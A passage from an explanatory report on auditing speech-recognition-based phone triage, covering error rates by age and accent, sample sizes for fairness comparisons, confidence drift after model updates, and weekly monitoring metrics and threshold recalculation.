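| Older adults | 0.2% to 2.9% | 18.6% to 52.6% |
| People with accents | 2.2% to 6.8% | 7.5% to 62.5% |

The English and Chinese results aren't directly comparable. The "older" English speakers were 50 or over, which includes many people whose voices have hardly aged, and the Chinese error rates are based on characters instead of words. The accented English came from non-native speakers, while the accented Chinese came from speakers of regional varieties of Mandarin. Even so, a service that operates in another language can't rely on English results.

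Even in English, the seven recognisers had error rates between 38.7% and 73.9% on recordings of fewer than six words. Many of these recordings contain sounds like "hmm", which matter little in a symptom check, but people also tend to answer yes-or-no questions in a few words.

However, apparent differences between groups can be misleading. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) note that studies disagree about whether recognisers understand older adults better or worse than younger ones. They examined recordings of 593 people giving commands to a smart speaker. People aged 31 to 45 seemed the hardest to understand, but the difference disappeared when they compared people who were alike in gender, ethnicity and other respects. Black speakers still had higher error rates after this adjustment.

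Herron and colleagues recommend averaging each speaker's results first, so that a few talkative people don't dominate. They calculate that it takes about 35 speakers per group to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in word error rate, and more recordings of the same people help only a little. CareCall phoned each person 28 times in two weeks. Auditors should sample many different people, because 28 calls to one man with a strong accent are poor evidence about other people with that accent.

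Estimating missed cases by group takes far more data than comparing word error rates. Each group would need 1,500 audited calls with no misses to bring the upper limit on its miss rate down to 0.2%. Higham and colleagues found no significant differences in Dora's call outcomes by age, gender or ethnicity, but their study included only 37 Black and 71 Asian patients. It also had only about two unplanned changes in total, too few to compare miss rates between groups. For small groups, realistic test calls are probably the only practical option.

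### Drift and when to set a new threshold

Even a careful estimate of missed cases goes out of date, because new callers, a reworded question or a model update can change how often answers with a confidence of 0.95 are wrong. Engineers call this drift. If an update made the classifier more confident but no more accurate, the system would flag fewer calls, and staff might mistake this for an improvement.

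Replacing the speech recogniser is especially risky if the system uses the recogniser's confidence scores. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) found that confidence scores differed greatly between two recognisers and also varied with the speaker's emotion and the length of the utterance.

The phone connection can also affect how many errors speech recognisers make. When Tay and colleagues processed conversational Korean to imitate an older type of mobile phone connection, the average error rate across the seven recognisers rose from 19.5% to 47.6%.

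Staff can sometimes correct the confidence scores without replacing the recogniser. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) describes a separate model that estimates whether each recognised word is right. The researchers trained this model on 20,000 utterances from a new collection of speech, without changing the recogniser. The largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence bin was 12% for the separate model and 47% for softmax confidence.

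Changing the questions can also alter the balance between missed cases and false flags. In June 2020, NHS 111 updated its questions to include loss of taste or smell. The share of seriously ill callers it judged urgent rose from 73.2% to 85.7%, while the share of other callers it judged non-urgent fell from 62.7% to 51.5%. Marincowitz and colleagues studied only 98 seriously ill callers in the later period, and the epidemic was also changing, so the update may not explain the whole shift.

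Before an update goes live, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same labelled recordings and compare their errors above the threshold. Once the update is live, they can use weekly figures to find changes that the recordings did not include.

| What to track each week | What should prompt a closer look |
|---|---|
| Share of calls that each trigger flags | A rise or fall outside the range of recent weeks |
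| Share of flagged calls that needed a person | A fall, which may mean more false flags, or a rise, which may mean more illness among callers |
| Error rate at each level of confidence | Clearly more than 5% wrong at a confidence of 0.95 |
| Misses in audit samples, added up over several weeks | An upper limit above the miss rate the service has agreed to accept |
| Misses in test calls, by age group and language | One group doing worse than the others |
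| Hang-ups and unanswered calls, by group | A rise in any group |

The first row is the easiest to track because it needs no labels, but the share of flagged calls can stay steady while the number of missed cases rises. This may happen, for example, if a new dialect leads to more confident errors. Only audits and test calls would show the increase.

Designers should recalculate the threshold after any change to the recogniser, the classifier or the questions. They should also recalculate it when the error rate near the threshold has clearly changed, or when the audit limit rises above the agreed miss rate. But if the new errors have high confidence, a different threshold will hardly help, and the designers need a new rule or more training data.

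A single miss in an audit is a reason to find out what went wrong in that call, but it is weak evidence that the system has got worse. If the service in the example audits 300 calls a week and nothing changes, it will find at least one miss in about a third of weeks. It will find two or more in only about 5% of weeks, so two misses in a week would be a more sensible threshold for suspecting a decline.
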